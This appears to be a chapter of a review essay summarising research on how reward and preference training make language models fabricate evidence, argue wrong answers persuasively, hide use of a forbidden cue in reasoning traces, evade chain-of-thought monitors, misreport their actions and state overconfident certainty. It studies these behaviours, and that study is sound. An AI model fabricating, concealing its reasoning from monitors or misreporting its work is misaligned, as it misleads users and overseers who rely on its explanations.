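Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a language model to persuade another model. They adapted 1,221 criminal trials from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The first model, acting as prosecutor, received a list of the evidence and argued for conviction over three rounds. The second, acting as juror, stated a probability of guilt after each round. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the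 prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but the reward did not measure honesty.

The researchers trained two small prosecutor models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models initially raised the probability of guilt by 49 and 37 percentage points with a "stubborn" juror that started at 10%. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different forbidden tactics per trial rose by more than 25%.

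In one case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. It also told the juror that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Wei and colleagues classify that sentence as "belief coercion", because the model is telling the juror what to believe. Training had also shaped the stated confidence for its effect on the listener. The model also fabricated information in two settings outside the training data, where it had to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutritional advice.

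The team checked 8,800 sets of arguments for 42 tactics and estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with a more convinced juror, adjusting for differences between cases and prompts. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion had some of the strongest associations, as did some legitimate tactics, including logical argument. These are correlations, but they suggest that the prosecutor could have got a high reward honestly and that the reward did not favour honest tactics over dishonest ones.

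The result is less surprising given that the juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, this one was free to invent evidence. The experiment shows what a model may learn from a trusting reader who cannot check anything. A reader who actually looked up the evidence would give a fabricator less reward.

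The smaller prosecutor used false information more often when the juror was more sceptical. By the end of training, it did so in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. The stubborn juror demanded strong proof but could not verify it, which may have made inventing evidence more rewarding. Raters who insist on detailed evidence without checking it could encourage the same behaviour.

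Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. As training continued, the models became more likely to say yes to the same claims, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. The team infers that the models sometimes fail to recognise their own fabrications. That is plausible, but training to argue for conviction may also have made the models more inclined to call any incriminating claim true.

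The team tried several remedies. Where a table cell gives two figures, the first is for the smaller prosecutor and the second for the larger one.

| Remedy | Effect on the number of forbidden tactics |
|---|---|
| Defining permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt | Reduced by 6.2% and 13.8% before training, but the benefit faded during training |
| Adding examples of honest arguments | Reduced by 16% to 45% before training, depending on the model and examples, but this also faded |
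| Defining the tactics and penalising each forbidden one | Reduced by 56.7% and 55.3% after 200 training steps |
| Combining definitions, examples from GPT-5.4-mini and penalties | Reduced by 72.1% and 60.5% after 200 training steps |
| Training the model to recognise fabrications | Almost no change, although recognition became nearly perfect |

Instructions were unreliable because the reward still favoured the behaviour they prohibited. In some cases, the trained model's reasoning trace showed that it had recognised the prohibited tactics, but its argument used them anyway. Penalties worked better because they changed the reward, but they also made the prosecutors less persuasive. With definitions and penalties, the rise in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% and 26.0% over training, compared with about 76% and 132% when persuasion was the only reward and no tactics were listed.

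Penalties also reduced coercion (pressuring the juror) more than distortion (misrepresenting or inventing evidence). Distortion is the greater danger in an explanation that readers cannot check.

These reductions depend on the judgment of a single language model, which played the juror, identified the forbidden tactics and supplied the penalties. A prosecutor trained against it could learn to hide fabrications from it as well as to make fewer of them. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, including some from models trained with penalties, but they were reviewing its verdicts rather than judging independently, which makes agreement easier. The persuaders were also small. An additional test with a 14-billion-parameter model gave a similar pattern, but the team did not train larger models or use human jurors.

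### Rewarding correct decisions

Shu and colleagues implemented their decision objective in a method called HD-RL, which uses much the same parts as these persuasion studies. Like the reward model that selected political arguments, theirs learned from records of how people responded, but it predicted correct decisions instead of changes of opinion.

Readers had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The human posts were written on Reddit before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each one and then wrote a new post of similar length from the summary. Three leading language models supplied hints about what to look for, such as em dashes or run-on sentences. The hints never said who had written the post, because Shu and colleagues wanted readers to return to the text instead of accepting a verdict.

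Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers made 21,263 decisions with these hints. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator of human readers. It consisted of five small networks whose input was the internal state of Qwen 3.6, an open-source language model, as it processed a post and a hint. On new posts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of people's decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the posts. This difference shows that the hints affected people's decisions and that the simulator had learned some of that effect.

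The team then trained Qwen to write new hints. If the simulator gave a hint a chance q of leading to the correct decision, its reward was

r = max(1 + ln q, −5).

Because the reward uses a logarithm, improving the worst hints increases it the most. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising q from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. Training also applied the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and a small penalty for long explanations.

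For comparison, the team trained three other versions of Qwen. The first learned from decisions simulated by a language model instead of decisions made by the volunteers. The second was rewarded for correctly identifying the author itself after writing the hints. The third learned from an AI judge's preferences between pairs of hints. In the final test, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts, and each person saw hints from only one version.

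The estimates in the table come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in post difficulty and participant skill. Discrimination here means how much more often participants said "AI" about an AI post than about a human one.

| What the hints were trained on | Participants | AI posts identified | Human posts identified | Overall accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from real people | 230 | 60.7% | 66.6% | 63.7% | 27.3 points |
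| Correct decisions, predicted from simulated people | 136 | 48.2% | 61.8% | 55.1% | 10.0 points |
| The model's own correct answers | 119 | 48.1% | 61.0% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| An AI judge's preferences | 208 | 44.3% | 57.6% | 51.0% | 1.9 points |

People who saw the HD-RL hints became better at identifying both AI-written and human-written posts, so the gain didn't come from a general tendency to answer "AI" or "human". People who saw hints trained on the AI judge's preferences were about equally likely to answer "AI" whether a human or an AI had written the post. The 95% confidence intervals for overall accuracy were 60.4% to 66.8% with the HD-RL hints and 47.5% to 54.5% with the hints trained on the judge's preferences.

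The judge's preferences seem to have been so unhelpful because it chose hints that sounded apt, whether or not they led readers to the right answer. It tended to choose hints that pointed to signs of a human author, such as informal language. These made up 83.6% of its preferred hints for AI posts. One AI post, for example, described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint about the informal words makes the author seem human, while one about the neatly balanced phrasing makes the author seem artificial. In the original data, volunteers identified 65.3% of AI posts when the hint focused on signs of AI, but only 37.3% when it focused on signs of a human.

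This comparison alone doesn't show that decisions are a better target than preferences, because the judge also wasn't told who had written each post. The HD-RL reward used the correct answers, but so did the other two alternatives, and people who saw their hints were right only about 55% of the time. Correct answers were therefore not enough without good information about human readers. The language model that replaced the volunteers was a poor substitute because it was right 76.4% of the time, and a hint that helps a reader who can already recognise AI writing may do little for one who can't.

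The group sizes, which Shu and colleagues attribute to random assignment, are too unequal to be due to chance if each person was equally likely to join any group. Each group would then have had about 173 people, with a typical deviation of about 11, yet one had 230 and another had 119. The assignment probabilities may have been unequal, which would be harmless. But if people dropped out of some groups more often than others, the remaining participants may not have been comparable.

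HD-RL has so far improved decisions on only one task, and all the AI posts in that task came from the same model and procedure. Some of the learned hints may work only on that model's habits. No group judged the posts without hints, so the test doesn't show how much the best hints improved on people's unaided judgment.

No group saw a verdict either. The version of Qwen trained to identify authors was right 85.7% of the time on test posts, so a reader who copied its answers would have done far better than the HD-RL group. Hints without verdicts may be suitable when people need to make up their own minds. But testing only such hints leaves open whether the method would reduce false acceptance with a chatbot, which normally gives an answer along with its reasons.

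Finally, the preferences came from a model, not from people, so the 51.0% figure doesn't estimate what would happen if developers trained explanations on human ratings. People might also prefer hints about human informality, as the model did, or they might prefer the hints that help them. The volunteers saw only one hint per post, so their responses don't show which kind people prefer.

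## Training experiments in which misleading explanations were not intended

The prosecutor models trained on Old Bailey trials learned to invent evidence because a juror's belief in guilt was almost their only reward. Chatbot developers usually reward responses that raters judge to be right or prefer to another response instead. Wen and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of whether this ordinary training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. People's approval of the answers rose sharply, and so did the rate at which they accepted wrong ones. But a later reanalysis found that the information needed to answer most of the questions had been left out during training, which changes how the result should be interpreted.

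### Approval without accuracy

One of the two tasks was answering questions from QuALITY, a collection of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task was solving programming problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as right only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

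The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. The team first trained them to imitate example solutions, then used PPO to train them on an automatic reward. For question answering, the team tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, and a general one, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' responses. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the testing of hurried evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

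People then judged the results. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question to decide which option was right, and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Nobody told them whether a response came from the model before or after preference training. The team had already dropped recruits who did badly during practice, especially those who simply agreed with the model.

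| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False-acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved under any of these rewards. For the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change as −1.8 points.

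The increase in accepted wrong answers can be calculated from the changes in approval, error rate and correctness. Approval counts all accepted answers, while the error rate counts accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Adding the two and subtracting the share of right answers gives twice the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted. With the general reward model, this share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 percentage points, nearly the whole gain in approval. If correctness didn't change under the other two rewards, the share rose by about 14 points in programming, again nearly the whole gain, and by 10.8 points with the task-specific reward model. Approval rose by only 6.0 points in that last case, so evaluators must have accepted fewer right answers than before.

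The team measured false acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When a question has only two options, the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, so only its explanation changed. The increases of 24.1 and 23.5 points in question answering are therefore effects of the explanation. The programs came without written explanations, so the 18.3-point increase for programming reflects changes in the code.

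Evaluators had only three minutes, although a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read. Even before the language model's preference training, their verdicts on the questions were wrong more than 40% of the time, when random guessing would have been wrong half the time. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time.

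Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the result. The programming figure comes from only ten people (p = 0.049). Evaluators also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for questions with both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

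The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after preference training. Before training, the evidence was often irrelevant, or the argument switched from defending one option to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. In one example, about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics formatted as quotations, which the evaluator took as proof that the answer was right.

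The trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on a few tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the tests its evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong because its error was in a clearly separate function.

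Other researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deliberate deception. It almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model trained to insert flaws on cue. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, it did little better than guessing.

The researchers also trained control models on correctness alone and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance rose much less than with the other rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was right more often, but it had not been rewarded for good arguments, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". In programming, where a reader can run the answer, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Rewarding correctness alone seems to avoid teaching a model to persuade,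 but it also doesn't teach the model to explain its answers.

### The missing passages

Three researchers who wanted to build on this experiment reran the question-answering part from the published code. Their trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. Looking for the cause, they found that the training had hidden most of the relevant text.

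Neither reward model was given the passage. Each scored responses using only the question and the two options, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, so for most questions it could only guess the answer and argue persuasively for it. When the critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that the shortened one lacked the necessary information for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

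The original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission, and the critics found no mention of the shortening.

The critics then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. The model being trained reasoned before answering instead of justifying its answer afterwards. The reward model was told, among other new instructions, to distrust any quotation that a checker hadn't matched to the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The critics saw no reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing the task better.

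This reversal has several possible causes, because the critics changed several things at once. When they again hid the passage from the reward model and truncated it for the model in training, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the full passage, and the new model or the new instructions must be why accuracy stopped falling. The critics repaired only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

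The critics also didn't ask people to judge the repaired model's arguments, so the most important question, whether its wrong answers became more convincing, remains open. They counted reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, but a model can become more misleading while its accuracy improves. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the false-acceptance rate rose from 47% to 60%, accepted wrong answers would fall from 24% of all answers to 17%. People would be better off overall, but they would find each remaining error harder to catch. The repaired experiment is compatible with either this outcome or a fall in false acceptance.

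The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

The original team replied that the limited information was part of the design. A reward model without the passage was meant to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long source. The team added that shortening long texts is common in widely used training software, and that nobody had instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree but maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

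The reply is a reasonable defense of withholding the passage from the reward model, since people often judge answers without having read the sources. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about a document will give it the document. Without the passage, the model had little opportunity to become more accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would improve the answers or the arguments when it could improve either.

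However, accuracy rose in the original work when the team rewarded correctness itself, presumably with the same shortened passages. This complicates the criticism. Some questions were answerable from the opening lines, and the wording of the options may have given others away. If so, the model had some room to improve, and the general reward model failed to bring about that improvement because it couldn't identify right answers.

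### What survives the reanalysis

The human measurements still stand, since the critics didn't repeat them or dispute that people accepted more wrong answers after training. Arguments trained to score well with the reward model also worked on the evaluators, even though the evaluators had the passage and the reward model didn't. This is good evidence that tricks learned from a judge that can't check answers can also work on people who can check them a little.

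The broader claim that a standard training pipeline produces this effect has much weaker support. In the repaired version, the reward model could compare an answer with the text, and training made the answers better. The original result is therefore most relevant to questions where raters can't see the evidence and the model doesn't have it either, such as obscure technical questions the model knows little about. It is a poor guide to how training affects answers about a document everyone can read.

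*The Policy Cliff* treats the original experiment as compelling evidence of such effects, but it reproduces the published numbers, so it isn't independent support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests related behaviour by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. In a set of marketplace tasks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, as the theory predicts, but counting such language doesn't measure how many wrong answers people would accept because of it.

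*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined a less closely related behaviour, in which a model responds to a harmful request with an answer that only looks harmful. Publicly available models did this slightly less often after DPO, a form of preference training, than after imitation training alone, but the comparison included too few models to draw a conclusion from the difference (p = 0.44).

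Much newer and larger systems also give misleading accounts of themselves against their developers' wishes. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The article as quoted doesn't identify which part of the training caused this, so we can't tell from it whether training for approval was to blame.

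### Using a forbidden cue without admitting it

A reward model that has the passage can check an answer against the evidence, but it can't check how the model reached that answer. An explanation can therefore misreport the model's reasoning without being penalized. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* by putting a useful cue in the prompt and telling the model not to use it.

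In their "Math Book" task, the model solves a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt contains a short book of worked problems, including the one the model has to solve, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model fills a gap with a male or female pronoun, as in "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service". The model is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job. The answer is ambiguous, so the researchers recorded how often the model chose the stereotypical pronoun.

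To see whether the model used the cue, the researchers ran each prompt again without it. In Math Book, they replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one. A model that does better with the relevant solution than without it must be using it. In BiasQA, they replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Another language model then checked the reasoning trace for an acknowledgment that the cue had been used. The reward model scored the trace as part of the response.

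The reward model scored correct answers higher than wrong ones. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the reward model gave lower scores to correct responses that admitted using them, so a model could get the highest reward by using the solutions without saying so. When the researchers removed the instruction, the reward model did not penalise the admission.

Ferreira and colleagues used the reward model for best-of-N selection from sets of 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B, and to train Llama with DPO on pairs of its best-scoring and worst-scoring responses. In the table, the effect of the cue is the difference it made to accuracy in Math Book, or to the rate of stereotypical answers in BiasQA. An admission is a response that acknowledges using the cue. All figures are for the larger of two reward models.

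| Task and method | Effect of the cue, before and after | Admissions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book, best of 16 | 18.8 → 15.0 points | 2.7% → 1.7% |
| Math Book, DPO | 18.1 → 23.9 points | 1.6% → 4.3% |
| BiasQA, best of 16 | 7.6 → 20.9 points | 23.3% → 30.3% |
| BiasQA, DPO | 4.8 → 17.6 points | 26.3% → 25.8% |

The paper gives prominence to the first row, Math Book, where selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%. These figures don't establish that the model cheated more or became less honest. Accuracy without the solution also rose, from 56.4% to 78.6%, because the reward model was good at picking out correct work, so the advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. As a share of the errors made without it, however, the advantage grew, with the solution eliminating 43% of those errors before selection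 and 70% after. The model's reliance on the solution therefore fell by one measure and rose by the other, and the fall in admissions is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

On Math Book, DPO training raised accuracy from 74.8% to 81.6% when the solution was available, but only from 56.7% to 57.7% when it wasn't. Most of the improvement came from using the solution, even though the prompt had forbidden it. After training, responses admitted this slightly more often, but more than 95% still didn't mention the solution.

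In BiasQA, reliance on the cue clearly increased with this reward model, but the evidence of concealment is weaker. Admissions of using the cue were fairly common and became more common with best-of-16 selection. The model used to detect them was also unreliable on this task. In a check of 100 responses, it agreed with the researchers 79% of the time and mainly erred by flagging admissions that weren't there. The smaller reward model had less effect. It raised the influence of the profession from 4.8 to 7.9 points when the model gave its single most likely response, and lowered it slightly when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses.

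The researchers also counted responses that gave the right or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present and didn't admit using it. With the larger reward model, DPO raised the share of such responses from 13.7% to 20.8% in BiasQA and from 24.8% to 27.2% in Math Book. Some of these answers probably changed by chance. Before DPO, the solution raised accuracy in Math Book by only 18.1 points, so at least 6.7% of problems must have been answered correctly only when the solution was missing, which using the solution can't explain.

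Nobody showed these explanations to readers, and most of the Math Book answers were right, so the experiment doesn't measure how often readers accept wrong answers. The risk is that readers would misjudge how reliable the system is. Someone who sees answers that are right 82% of the time, with working that looks independent, would expect similar accuracy on new problems, but the model is right only 58% of the time when it has no solution to copy.

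### Showing the reward model a counterfactual test

As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model the information it lacked. For each response, they sampled a second response to the same prompt with the cue removed. If the two answers differed, they added a sentence to the first response before the reward model scored it. In Math Book, the sentence acknowledged using the solutions, and in BiasQA, it acknowledged relying on stereotypes. The reward model already gave lower scores to responses with such admissions, so it needed no further training.

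They tried two rules for adding the sentence. Under the looser rule, they added it whenever the cue changed the answer. Under the stricter rule, they added it only if the cue changed the answer to one that was right or stereotypical. The stricter rule picks out harmful reliance more precisely, but developers can apply it only if they know which answer is right or stereotypical.

With best-of-16 selection and the stricter rule, accuracy in Math Book fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, about 41% of the way to the model's 78.6% accuracy without the solution. Stereotypical answers in BiasQA fell from 72.4% to 57.5%, about 71% of the way to the rate without the profession. With the looser rule, the rates fell only 9% of the way in Math Book and 32% in BiasQA. Adding the sentence to every response instead had little effect, so the benefit came from attaching it to the right responses.

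The results with DPO were more mixed. In BiasQA, the share of responses that depended on the cue without disclosing it fell from 20.8% to 10.7% with the looser rule and 12.3% with the stricter one. In Math Book, it fell from 27.2% to 23.6% with the stricter rule but rose to 28.3% with the looser one. A calculation can give a different result on a second attempt for many reasons, so a changed answer is probably a less reliable sign of cheating in algebra than in choosing a pronoun.

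The remedy did more to reduce use of the cue than to make models disclose it. With best-of-16 selection and the stricter rule, the rate of admitting use of the cue hardly changed, at 1.8% in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA. The reward model was mostly choosing responses that didn't rely on the cue. That is a good outcome if the model isn't allowed to use the cue, but it would be less useful where a model may use a source as long as it says so.

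The main practical difficulty is that developers must know what to remove. They can easily delete a planted solution or replace the word "toolmaker", but it is much harder to test for a shortcut that nobody has thought of, or to remove a subtle one without changing the question. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a language model could look for a set list of protected features and rewrite prompts automatically, but this would miss anything not on the list.

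### Keeping reasoning traces away from graders

Another response is to show the grader only the final answer. In Math Book, the reward model also saw the reasoning trace and penalised honest admissions in it. If it had scored only the final answer, an honest trace would not have lowered the model's reward, and a separate monitor could have checked the trace for signs of cheating.

Penalising bad behaviour in a model's reasoning trace can teach the model to hide that behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who had a monitor check reasoning traces throughout training and found that the model learned to write traces that misled the monitor. A model can avoid a penalty for admitting a plan to cheat either by not cheating or by not mentioning the plan, and the grader may be unable to tell which the model has done.

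According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but researchers fear that this advantage may not last if training changes. OpenAI regards scoring the reasoning directly as one of the clearest threats to this advantage, because a model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. The company therefore tries to keep its graders from seeing the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

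*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group outside OpenAI, describes an error that gave graders access to reasoning traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the traces less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A single accident that did little detectable damage doesn't show that it would be safe to reward the content of traces deliberately and repeatedly.

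Traces may also become less informative even when they are withheld, because the same network produces the trace and the final response, and habits that training rewards in one could spread to the other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

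The policy also has a drawback, because a grader who can't see the trace can't penalise a model that openly copies a forbidden solution there, and will reward the correct answer. Developers have to find the problem through separate monitoring and then fix the task, for example by removing the solution from the prompt. If they instead penalise the model for what the monitor finds, they give it an incentive to hide what it is doing again.

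Hiding reasoning traces from graders protects only text that does not affect the reward. The explanations a chatbot writes for its user are normally part of what raters score, as the arguments in the QuALITY experiment were, so training still favors persuasive explanations even if it does not favor persuasive reasoning traces.

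## What preference training does to stated confidence

How preference training affects a chatbot's stated confidence depends on how raters react to hedges, what the reward model learns from those reactions, and how the language model adjusts to the reward.

A model's "confidence" can mean three things. Its internal probability is the chance it assigns to the words of an answer as it generates them. Its stated number is what it writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The assertiveness of its prose is how sure it sounds, which depends on hedges, tone and detail. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse, and that users see only the text.

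### From raters to reward models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence at each stage of training, using models from 2023 and earlier. To see what raters preferred, they examined four datasets of comparisons used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Raters were mildly biased against hedging but did not favor emphasis. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, while emphatic wording such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.95% of rejected responses and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

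The team also tested the reward model itself by giving it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for preference training, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one.

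The raters' own bias was far weaker. If "9% less often" means they chose the hedged response in about 45.5% of pairs, the same formula gives a gap of only 0.18. The reward model may have amplified the bias, but the test design could also explain the difference. The test varied only the wording, while hedged and plain responses in real comparisons differ in many other ways, which would dilute the effect of a hedge. The openings in the test also contained no answer, unlike the responses the reward model was trained on, so the exact scores are less informative than their order.

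Raters' dislike of hedging teaches a model to leave out its doubts and state its answers plainly. If raters instead liked emphasis, training would fill answers with phrases such as "I'm 100% sure", which a developer could easily find and penalise. But readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, so penalising claims of certainty would do little good. Developers would have to reward hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong.

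The deployed models the team tested behaved much like this. When a prompt didn't mention confidence, only about 5% of their answers to multiple-choice questions expressed any. When a prompt asked for it, 65% did, and six of the nine models used emphatic wording significantly more often than hedges. This fits the reward scores, because a model that must express some degree of confidence scores higher with emphasis than with a hedge. GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they used emphasis before preference training, and did the opposite after it.

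Raters may have had a good reason to score hedged answers lower. In these tests, the models were right in 53% of their emphatic answers and 32% of their hedged ones, so a rater who couldn't check an answer could reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error. But a model trained on those ratings can learn to remove the hedge and keep the error, which makes wrong answers harder to recognise.

### Numerical confidence before and after training

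In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked small open models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference training and concentrated near the top afterwards, both in a Llama 3 model trained with PPO and in a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO.

To test whether reward models encourage this, the team took pairs of better and worse responses from the RewardBench test set and added a random confidence score to each response. Given two copies of the same response, reward models consistently rated the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 above the one with a score of 0 to 3, even when the response was bad. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without the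 scores.

This seems to conflict with the finding that raters don't like emphasis. However, every response in the comparisons had either a high or a low confidence score, so the test can't separate a liking for high scores from a dislike of low ones. A numerical scale also has no equivalent of a plain statement, so a model that has to give a number can avoid sounding doubtful only by giving a high one.

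Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They made high-confidence and low-confidence versions of both the chosen and the rejected response in each training pair. They then trained the reward model to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one for the chosen response, and the reverse for the rejected one.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. The system removes the confidence statement, obtains a score r̂ for the rest of the response, and compares it with a running average of recent scores, r̄. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

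r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − ½).

A response that scores one point above average gains another point if the model claims full confidence and loses a point if it claims none. The adjustments are reversed for a response that scores one point below average.

The table shows Llama 3's results on the common-sense questions. Calibration error (expected calibration error) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, so 0 is perfect. Ranking is how often a random right answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, and guessing would give 50%.

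| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 58.9% |
| PPO, without requests for confidence | 76.4% | 0.173 | 58.2% |
| PPO, with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 51.1% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 58.4% |

The second row doesn't fit the claim in the paper's summary that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. For Llama 3, ordinary PPO lowered calibration error in 9 of 12 tests (six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning), probably because the answers improved and high confidence became more justified. The damage is clearer in the third row, where some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the uncorrected reward model scored it as part of the reply. Calibration error was then higher than after imitation training in 9 of the 12 tests. On the common-sense questions, stated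 confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Both corrections reduced calibration error without much loss of accuracy, but neither improved ranking on these questions beyond its level before preference training. They seem to have lowered stated confidence overall more than they helped the model recognise its mistakes. They also left large calibration errors on hard tasks. When Llama 3 answered grade-school maths problems without showing its working, it was right about 10% of the time, and its calibration error was still 0.80 after PPO-C.

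Neither method checks responses against correct answers, so both are easy to apply, but they tie confidence to the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives a convincing error a high score, both methods encourage high confidence in it. PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule. Its reward is linear in s, so the best policy is to state 100% confidence whenever a response is likely to score above average and 0% otherwise.

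### Rewarding calibration directly

If developers know the correct answers, they can use a proper rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer, and then state a probability q that its answer was right. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

R = o − (q − o)²,

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier penalty described in the section on theory.

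Combining the two terms prevents an obvious trick. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With RLCR, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p².

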